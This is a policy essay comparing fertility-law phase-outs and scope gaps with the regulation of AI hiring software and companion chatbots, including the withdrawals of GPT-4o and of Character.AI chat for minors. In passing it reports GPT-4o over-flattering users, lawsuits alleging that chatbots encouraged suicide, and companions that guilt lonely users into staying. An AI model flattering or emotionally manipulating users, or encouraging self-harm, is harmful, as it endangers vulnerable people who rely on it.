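### A hiring system that changes every month

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software in October 2027 to rank job applicants, and the supplier updates it every month. The software is exempt on 2 December 2027. Whether it is still exempt a year later depends on what the updates do.

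The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which is a change that the supplier did not plan for in its original conformity assessment and that either affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A conformity assessment is the check that a new high-risk system must pass before sale. An exempt system never needed one, so its supplier will struggle to argue that it had planned a change in that assessment. No court has yet applied the test to hiring software, so the last column below is a forecast.

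| Update | What changes | Likely effect on the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | A security fix | Keeps it |
| February | Support for another CV file format | Keeps it |
| March | Retraining on the past year's applications | Doubtful; probably loses it if accuracy or the treatment of different groups shifts noticeably |
| April | A different general-purpose model underneath | Probably loses it |
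| May | A new feature that ranks existing staff for redundancy | Loses it, because the purpose has changed |

Small changes are harder to judge because they add up. If each monthly update reverses the decision on a random 2% of applicants, no single update looks important, but after twelve the software would decide about 19% of cases differently from the version sold in October. Regulators should therefore compare each update with the version on the market at the deadline, and suppliers should have to keep a working copy of that version.

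A supplier can protect its exemption in three ways that appear lawful but don't help applicants. It can freeze the design and release only security fixes. It can put new features in a separate product that complies with the Act, while existing customers keep the old one. It can also build in adjustable settings before the deadline, so that an employer can later change the pass mark without changing the design.

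Freezing the design could harm job applicants. If the supplier discovers in 2029 that its software marks down people with gaps in their employment, retraining it might count as a significant change, and the supplier would then have to pay for full compliance. Leaving the fault alone would cost less, at least until someone sued for discrimination. Lawmakers could remove this incentive by letting a supplier correct a documented fault without losing the exemption, provided it reports the correction and the test results to the regulator.

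The supplier may also be unable to control when its exemption ends. If its software runs on a rented general-purpose model, the developer may retire that model in 2028, and switching to the replacement could end the exemption. A supplier could avoid this by running a downloaded model on its own computers. For a company that improves its product every month, complying from the start is probably cheaper than taking all these precautions.

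### When a company withdraws a chatbot

The deadline for general-purpose models may matter less than it seems, because developers often retire models before it arrives. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so under Article 111 it had until August 2027 to make the model comply, but it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT a year and a half before that.

OpenAI first tried to withdraw GPT-4o in August 2025, when it removed the model from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users objected, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did. Companies that had built products on the model could keep using it for the time being, so they had more time to adjust than the users who were attached to it.

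OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this could have been several hundred thousand people, and they were probably the ones who cared most. But OpenAI also had reasons to retire the model. GPT-4o had flattered users too much in April 2025, and families had sued the company, alleging that the model had encouraged their relatives to kill themselves.

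Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, gave slightly more notice to its younger users. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit. They could still use other features, such as making stories with the characters. Parents had sued this company too after their children's suicides.

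It is unclear how most users coped after either withdrawal. Much of the public evidence comes from people upset enough to post online or talk to a journalist, so it offers little information about teenagers who moved on easily.

### Chatbot users and patients in mid-treatment

A patient whose clinic stops treatment and a user whose AI companion disappears have both arranged part of their lives around a service that someone else controls. A substitute may be available, but it isn't the same to them, because another donor can't provide a full sibling for a patient's child and another chatbot doesn't share the user's history with the old one.

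The patient's loss is more likely to be permanent than the chatbot user's. A woman of 41 who waits a year for a legislature to correct its mistake may not be able to conceive at 42. Most chatbot users can probably recover eventually, although suddenly losing the chatbot could be dangerous for someone already suicidal.

Fertility treatment also has a natural end. An exemption that lets parents have one more child expires when they have the child or stop trying. A friendship with a chatbot could continue for decades, so an exemption for existing users needs an end date or a regular review.

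The biggest difference is that a companion chatbot may harm its user, whereas nobody thinks a stored embryo harms the couple hoping to use it. Some users may be most attached to the chatbots that harm them most. A long exemption for children would have prolonged the risk that Character.AI was trying to end. Its rule still has some odd results, since a user aged 17 years and 11 months loses a companion but can have it back a month later.

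### What a fair phase-out needs

French clinics had about 19 months between the decree and the deadline. Character.AI gave its young users 27 days. ChatGPT users had 15 days' notice before the final withdrawal of GPT-4o and none before the first withdrawal. The length of notice should depend on what people have to rearrange and on how dangerous the product is. If a companion app is encouraging self-harm, the operator should stop that behaviour the same day, even if users need a few more weeks to say goodbye to a safer version.

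A replacement should be ready before the old service ends. France built up a new stock of sperm while using the old one, and its average wait held steady after the deadline. An operator could likewise let users try the new model alongside the old one for a month or two. It should also let them download their conversations and the instructions that gave the character its personality, so they can recreate some of it elsewhere. It needs to offer people who have talked about suicide a human to speak to, both before the service closes and for some time afterwards.

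Queensland's case-by-case approvals suit a few hundred patients with complicated histories. Officials could not consider several hundred thousand chatbot users individually, so the rules have to cover categories of users, such as adults who have used the service for at least six months. Legislators should first test these categories on real cases, including awkward ones like the couple who wanted to take turns at pregnancy.

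Existing users should not lose protection because a company broke the law without their knowledge. When New South Wales health officials found that Monash IVF might have exceeded the state's limit of five women per donor, the state paused some women's treatment and then gave them exemptions to finish it, as HealthTimes' *Major change to IVF treatments for donors and families* reports. The women had relied on the clinic in good faith, and regulators could still penalise the clinic.

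An exemption is easiest to justify when the people who benefit from it also bear the risk. An adult who wants three more months with a familiar AI companion mostly risks their own wellbeing. With hiring software, most of the risk falls on applicants. European law seems to get this backwards. It offers hiring software a potentially indefinite exemption but gives companion users no comparable right to a gradual ending.

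A fairer rule for hiring software would borrow from both Britain and France. Employers that already use an exempt system could finish their open recruitment rounds and keep the software until a fixed date, perhaps the August 2030 deadline that public authorities face. Suppliers could not sell it to new customers after December 2027. Until the fixed date, each employer would tell applicants that its software had not gone through the new checks, and would have a person reread any rejected application on request.

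## Activities and people beyond the law's reach

Lawmakers grant a legacy exemption on purpose, but some activities escape a law without anyone having decided that they should. A scope gap is an activity that causes the harm a law addresses but that the law does not cover. There are three common causes:

- The activity falls outside the law's definitions. A British company can sell fertility services online without a licence if it leaves egg collection and embryo transfer to a licensed clinic.
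- The activity takes place in another country. From 2004 to 2014, an Italian couple who needed a sperm donor could legally use one in Spain but not at home.
- The legislature lacks the authority. Canada's Parliament created a licensing system for fertility treatment in 2004, and the Supreme Court later ruled that most of it was a matter for the provinces.

Parliament can fix a bad definition by amending the law, and it can set conditions on what comes in from abroad. Better drafting helps much less when a legislature has no power over the subject.

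### Online clinics and add-ons

When the British Act passed in 1990, a fertility clinic was a physical place. The HFEA now describes companies that introduce patients to treatment and provide everything except the procedures that must take place on licensed premises. Some consist entirely of separate online services under one brand. A patient may deal with such a company for months and visit a licensed clinic only a few times.

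Many patients assume that the whole service is regulated. Some online companies encourage this assumption by publishing their own success rates or listing an "HFEA regulatory fee" among their prices, although the HFEA does not license them. A licensed clinic sometimes has an agreement with the online company that covers the quality of the company's work, but not always.

Apricity, a well-known company of this type, closed suddenly in December 2024. Only licensed clinics may store embryos, so its patients' embryos should have been in laboratories that the HFEA inspects. But the HFEA had no licence to suspend and no power to make the company finish treatments or hand its patients over in an orderly way.

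The HFEA wants Parliament to bring all British fertility services, online or not, under one broad definition. Such a definition would be hard to limit, since an app that predicts ovulation is arguably a fertility service too. A narrower rule could cover anyone who is paid to arrange treatment that needs a licence. That would include companies like Apricity but not the apps.

Treatment add-ons are a gap in the regulation of licensed clinics. Clinics sell these extra tests, drugs and procedures alongside IVF, often with little evidence that they help. One example is endometrial scratching, in which a doctor scrapes the lining of the uterus before IVF in the hope that an embryo will implant more easily. Sarah Lensen and colleagues tested it on 1,364 women in a trial that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2019. The live birth rate was 26.1% both with and without the scratch.

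A patient who buys a useless add-on wastes money, may suffer some discomfort, and may put off a decision that would have helped her more. The HFEA publishes ratings of the evidence for common add-ons but has little or no power to stop clinics from selling them. It has asked for patient protection to become an explicit principle of the Act, which would give it stronger grounds to act.

### Sperm donors from apps

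In informal donation, people meet through an app or a social media group and make their own arrangements without a clinic. Voxeurop's *Inside the 'Tinder for sperm'* (2026) describes Y Factor, an app that launched in the EU in autumn 2025 and asks new users to choose between IVF, home insemination and intercourse. In Britain, *Risk Assessment* (Willows, 2026) reported on an event about the growing use of informal donation.

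British law covers some online sperm services. In 2010 a London court convicted two men of supplying sperm without a licence, after their website arranged for couriers to deliver it fresh to women's homes. A website that only introduces two adults is much harder to regulate, because they may then conceive through sex, as other couples do, and few people would want officials to monitor that.

A woman who uses an informal donor gives up the clinic's medical screening, the limit on families per donor and the entry in the register. A clinic's donor has no parental duties or rights. But if a single woman conceives at home with sperm from a man she met online, British law normally treats him as the child's father, so he can owe maintenance and can ask a court for contact.

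In 2022 a family court in Derby dealt with the case of a man who sought a role in the lives of some of the 15 children he had fathered after advertising on social media. He had fragile X syndrome, an inherited condition that can cause learning disabilities, and a clinic would almost certainly have turned him away.

Cases like this one show that serious harm happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Nobody registers informal donations, and families who are happy with their arrangements have no reason to go to court. The Dutch donor with at least 550 children was discovered partly because he had also donated through clinics, which kept some records.

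### Patients who travel

The most detailed survey of people who go abroad for treatment is old. A task force of ESHRE, the European professional society, collected questionnaires from 1,230 foreign patients at clinics in six countries during one month and published the results in 2010. Shenfield (2018), in *Cross border reproductive care*, summarises them. Overall, 55% of the patients said they had travelled for legal reasons, but the share varied enormously:

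| Patients living in | Treatment illegal or restricted at home | Hard to get access at home | Most common destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 80% | 7% | Czech Republic |
| Norway | 72% | 0% | Denmark |
| Italy | 71% | 3% | Switzerland |
| France | 65% | 12% | Belgium |
| Sweden | 57% | 13% | Denmark |
| Netherlands | 32% | 7% | Belgium |
| United Kingdom | 9% | 34% | Czech Republic |

Most patients went to a nearby country, but many British patients flew to the Czech Republic or Spain. British patients were also unusual in that few of them were avoiding a law, and they were older, with 64% aged 40 or more.

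The task force estimated that the six countries treated at least 11,000 to 14,000 foreign patients a year. Shenfield puts cross-border treatment at around 5% of the European total but says nobody knows the exact figure, because many national registries do not record where patients live.

Legal restrictions seem to be a less common reason for travel in later figures. *ART in Europe, 2019*, which compiles data from national registries, counts 33,003 cross-border IVF cycles in 13 countries. Cost was the main reason (43%), followed by poor quality at home (30%), and only 14% of patients had travelled because the treatment was illegal at home. These figures don't show that the law had stopped mattering, because the 13 countries did not include Belgium or Denmark, where most of the French, Norwegian and Swedish patients in the earlier survey had gone. The share citing cost had been 25% only a year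 before, so the answers evidently depend a lot on which clinics report.

Sperm and eggs cross borders, as patients do. According to *Retrospective Removal of Gamete Donor Anonymity* (Czarnowski, 2020), British clinics rely heavily on imported sperm, and clinics in Ontario import most of theirs. Imports are much easier to regulate than patients' travel, because a domestic clinic receives them. Britain accepts imported sperm only from identity-release donors, but it can't impose that condition on a clinic in Madrid that treats a woman from Leeds. Exports let a donor help create more families in total than any one country's limit allows.

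### Italy's Law 40

Before 2004, Italian clinics offered donor conception widely and lawfully. The two main restrictions, according to Prascina (2016) in *The Prohibition of Gametes' Donation*, were that public hospitals could not provide it and nobody could pay donors. Courts and ministerial circulars governed the rest. Law 40 of 19 February 2004 then banned a treatment that people were already using, which is the strictest kind of late regulation.

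Besides banning donors and setting a limit of three embryos, the law restricted treatment to opposite-sex couples with certified infertility. According to BioNews' *New Italian guidelines allow single women to transfer embryos*, the couple could not, in principle, withdraw their consent once the eggs were fertilised. Ministry guidelines also prevented doctors from testing embryos for genetic disease, allowing only visual inspection.

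Opponents tried Parliament first, then a referendum in June 2005. The referendum was invalid because only about a quarter of voters took part, and it needed half. Couples then went to court.

| Constitutional Court judgment | Effect |
|---|---|
| No 151, 8 May 2009 | Removed the limit of three embryos and the duty to transfer them all at once; the transfer must not endanger the woman's health |
| No 162, 10 June 2014 | Ended the ban on donor sperm and eggs for couples with complete and irreversible infertility |
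| No 96, 5 June 2015 | Opened treatment to fertile couples who could pass on a serious genetic disease |
| No 229, 11 November 2015 | Ended criminal penalties for doctors who select embryos without such a disease |

The 2009 judgment let doctors decide how many embryos a patient's treatment requires and freeze the ones they did not transfer. They should still create no more than the treatment requires, as BioDiritto's *Italian Constitutional Court* (2009) notes.

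*2014-2017. How medically assisted reproduction changed in Italy* (Malvasi, Signore and colleagues, 2017) reports that the number of couples in treatment rose from 63,800 in 2009 to 72,500 in 2012, and the number of babies from 10,800 to almost 12,000. Multiple births fell from 2.7% to 1.4%. These percentages are too low to include twins, so they probably refer to triplets and larger births. There were about 17 babies per 100 couples in both years. The figures suggest that the judgment made treatment safer rather than more successful, although the 2009 figures already include some time after it.

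The donor ban took longer to fall. In 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a narrower Austrian ban, and Italian judges referred their own law to the Constitutional Court. In November 2011 the European court's Grand Chamber reversed the Austrian decision because it held that countries have wide discretion over ethically sensitive questions. In May 2012 the Italian court decided "not to decide", as Prascina puts it, and sent the cases back to the lower courts to reconsider.

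Courts in Milan, Florence and Catania referred the question again in 2013. In the first two cases the husband produced no sperm, and in the third the wife had had early menopause. The Constitutional Court announced its decision on 9 April 2014 and published the judgment in June. It found the ban irrational because a law meant to treat infertility denied treatment to the couples with the most serious cases. It also found the ban disproportionate as a way of protecting children, because a child has no constitutional interest in being genetically related to both parents and adoption law already offered a model for letting people learn about their origins.

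Italy's 2014 judgment allowing donor treatment did not bring in enough donors. Malvasi and colleagues wrote in 2017 that very few couples had managed to get the treatment and that travel abroad, which had slowed, might start again. Egg donors were especially scarce, and Italian guidelines required them to have a swab for minor infections that no other European country required. Clinics turned to moving eggs across borders. *Exploring the pros and cons of new approaches for gamete cross-border donation*, which examines this practice, reports more than 16,000 donor-egg cycles in Italy since the judgment.

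Parts of Law 40 survive. The Italian Constitutional Court upheld the law's exclusion of female couples in 2019 and of single women in 2025. Its *Judgment No 69 Year 2025* (2025) holds that the constitution allows Parliament to admit single women but does not require it to. The court removed the rules that defeated the law's purpose or endangered patients, and left the rest to Parliament.

### Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act

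Italy's Parliament had the power to regulate fertility treatment but used it in ways that violated people's rights. Canada's Parliament had only limited power to regulate it, because under the constitution Parliament makes criminal law while the provinces run health care.

A royal commission began studying assisted reproduction in 1989 and assured the government it had the authority to legislate. After several failed bills, Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in 2004. The Act banned some practices outright, including human cloning and paying donors. It required licences for handling sperm, eggs and embryos, set up a national register, and created an agency to run both the licensing and the register.

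Quebec accepted the Act's outright bans as criminal law but argued that much of the rest regulated medicine. Its Court of Appeal agreed in 2008, and the federal government appealed. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled on 22 December 2010 in *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act*. Chief Justice McLachlin and three colleagues would have upheld the whole Act. They saw the licences as a way to make a ban precise, so that it stopped harmful practices and spared useful ones. Four other judges thought the contested sections were really about regulating a health service. The ninth, Justice Cromwell, agreed partly with each side, and his view decided the result.

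| Upheld | Beyond Parliament's authority |
|---|---|
| The rule that nobody may create an embryo without the donors' consent | Licences for handling sperm, eggs and embryos |
| The ban on taking sperm or eggs from minors, with narrow exceptions | The requirement to use licensed premises |
| Controls on reimbursing donors and surrogate mothers | The national register and most of its privacy rules |

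Canada kept its prohibitions but lost its licensing system and register. Paying a sperm donor remained a federal crime, but running a fertility clinic required no federal licence.

The agency had never had much to do. BioNews' *Canadian court hands fertility regulation to provinces* reported that the government had been waiting for the ruling before making regulations. The government announced in its 2012 budget that it would close the agency, and the health ministry took over the remaining work.

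The court could tell the provinces that they were free to fill the gap, but it couldn't make them legislate. Quebec had passed its own law in 2009, but Ontario, the largest province, did not follow. Czarnowski found in 2020 that Ontario had no donor register and no special rules on what clinics must record about donors. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis had warned of this kind of delay in a 2011 editorial, *Supreme Court of Canada Decision on the Assisted Human Reproduction Act*, whose full title includes the phrase "urgent need for action".

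### Whether strict rules only move a practice abroad

Opponents of strict rules often say that people will go elsewhere. For Italy's donor ban, the usual evidence is an estimate that 4,000 couples went abroad for a donor in 2012. The estimate comes from Medical Xpress' *Italy scraps ban on donor-assisted reproduction* (2014), which quotes a lawyer who called it conservative but was not neutral, having just won the case against the ban.

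Even if the number is right, it doesn't show that the ban merely moved the practice abroad. That depends on how many couples needed a donor. If 5,000 did, four in five travelled, but if 20,000 did, only one in five travelled, and the ban greatly changed the lives of the rest. Surveys at foreign clinics can't settle this, because they miss everyone who never travelled.

Money decides part of it. A couple who go to Spain must pay for flights, hotels and time off work as well as treatment, perhaps several times. In the 2025 Italian case, the lower court argued that the law discriminated against single women who could not afford this. The Constitutional Court replied that the inequality came from the existence of different laws abroad. Otherwise, it said, every country would have to copy "the most permissive of all existing foreign laws". That is a good answer to the constitutional argument,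 but it doesn't make the inequality any smaller. (Travel does not always favour the rich, though. Many of the patients in the 2019 figures had gone abroad because treatment there was cheaper.)

Whether a rule helps the people who stay depends on the rule. A well-designed limit on the number of embryos per transfer protects every patient treated at home, even if a few go abroad to avoid it. A ban on donors does nothing for infertile couples who stay. Supporters of Italy's ban defended it mainly for the sake of children, who would be certain of their biological origins. But couples who went to Spain used anonymous donors, so the resulting children were less likely to learn about their origins than if Italy had allowed identifiable donors.

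Governments must also decide how to treat families who return after treatment abroad. In another 2025 judgment, the Italian court held that when two women had a child in Italy after treatment abroad, the woman who had not given birth could be recognised as a parent, even though the couple could not lawfully have had the treatment in Italy. This seems right, because the child had broken no law and refusing the child a second parent would not have undone the treatment.

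Strict rules introduced late do push some people abroad, but that is not their only effect. People are most likely to leave when a country bans a treatment that they badly want and that neighbouring countries offer. Safety standards are less likely to drive them away, because few patients would travel to another country for a more dangerous treatment.

### General chatbots as companions and therapists

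Laws on AI companions have the same problem with definitions as the British fertility Act. People confide in general-purpose chatbots as well as in companion apps, and they may use the same program to fix a spreadsheet and to seek comfort after a divorce.

New York's law on AI companions covers systems *designed* to simulate an ongoing human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. California's covers systems *capable* of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. A company could argue that its general assistant falls outside New York's definition because it was designed for office work. That argument is harder to make in California, where the definition depends on what the chatbot can do.

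In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. A company that advertises an AI therapist clearly breaks this law, but a company whose general chatbot helps someone through panic attacks every night probably doesn't if nobody has called it therapy. The user may be at the same risk in both cases, just as a patient of an online fertility company may need as much protection as a patient of a licensed clinic.

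Legislators could base duties on how people use a chatbot instead of on what its maker says it is for. Any chatbot open to the public would have to respond safely when a user talks about suicide. Heavier duties, such as limits on features that encourage dependence, could apply once an operator's data show that many people use the chatbot for companionship. Operators might then avoid collecting this data, so the law would have to require them to measure such use.

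Britain has tried to close a gap in its Online Safety Act of 2023, which mainly covers search engines and services on which users share content with one another. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time and does not search the web can fall outside both categories. According to the Westminster Brief transcript, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs on 20 May 2026 that the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring "unregulated chatbots" under requirements on illegal content.

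A flexible power lets ministers extend the rules to a new type of chatbot without waiting years for another Act, but it protects nobody until they use it. The requirements he described are also about illegal content. They could matter a great deal when a chatbot encourages someone to commit suicide, because encouraging suicide is a crime in England, though they would do little about one that makes a lonely user feel guilty for logging off, which is unkind but legal.

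### Foreign services and downloaded models

An infertile couple needs several days to leave the country, while a chatbot user can take a few minutes to set up a VPN, a service that makes their computer appear to be somewhere else.

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of programmers in Italy on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered, while the use of tools for getting round the block rose. Programmers are much better at getting round blocks than most people, so the study is weak evidence about how a lonely pensioner would react.

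The block still did some good, because OpenAI added privacy information and an age check in order to return, and those changes helped people who would never have installed a VPN. A company that wants customers in a country has a reason to follow that country's rules. The EU's AI Act uses this incentive by covering foreign suppliers that sell in the EU, and even some that don't if customers use the system's output there. Like Britain's conditions on imported sperm, this approach works best when someone inside the country receives the product.

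A regulator can reach hiring software through the employer, which can't move its job applicants abroad. A foreign companion app may have no office or staff in the user's country. The regulator then has to work through app stores and payment companies, which can cut the app off from most of its users and income.

Neither method works on a model that people have already downloaded. In January 2025 the Italian authority acted against the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose app disappeared from Italian app stores. Anyone could still download DeepSeek's open models, and other companies could offer them to customers. Someone who runs a model alone at home is in much the same position as a couple who use an informal sperm donor. A government could stop that person only through a level of surveillance that would probably do more harm than the chatbot. But the government can still regulate businesses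 that build products on downloaded models. This leaves out a small number of determined users but covers most of the people who need protection, including nearly all job applicants.

### State and federal authority in the United States

Americans are also arguing about which level of government should regulate AI, but the doubts are almost the reverse of Canada's. Congress could very probably license companies that sell AI nationwide, because it has broad power over trade between states. State laws are less secure, because a valid federal law overrides any that conflict with it, and courts can strike down those that burden trade between states too heavily.

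Congress has so far declined to override the states on AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order could not itself cancel a state law, because that takes an Act of Congress or a court ruling. The three main federal proposals of December 2026 would leave tougher state laws in force. The states therefore remain the main source of American rules on companion chatbots and hiring software, and companies can expect lawsuits over the limits of the states' powers.

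Lawmakers should avoid Canada's outcome, in which one level of government lost its authority and the other did not act. The ten-year ban would have created such a gap deliberately, and a careless federal law could create one by accident. Suppose Congress set safety rules for the most advanced models and, in the same Act, overrode all state laws on AI. Job applicants in Illinois would lose their right to be told when an employer uses AI, and the federal rules would give them no protection in its place.

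Congress could avoid this by overriding a state rule only when a federal rule on the same subject takes effect. Another useful idea comes from Canada's Act, which let the federal government suspend certain provisions in any province that had equivalent laws. The Supreme Court upheld that section so far as it related to the valid parts of the Act. An American version would set a national minimum for hiring software and companion chatbots, and let a state that already met it keep its own system. Companies would still have the expense of following more than one set of rules, but every applicant and user would be covered by at least one.
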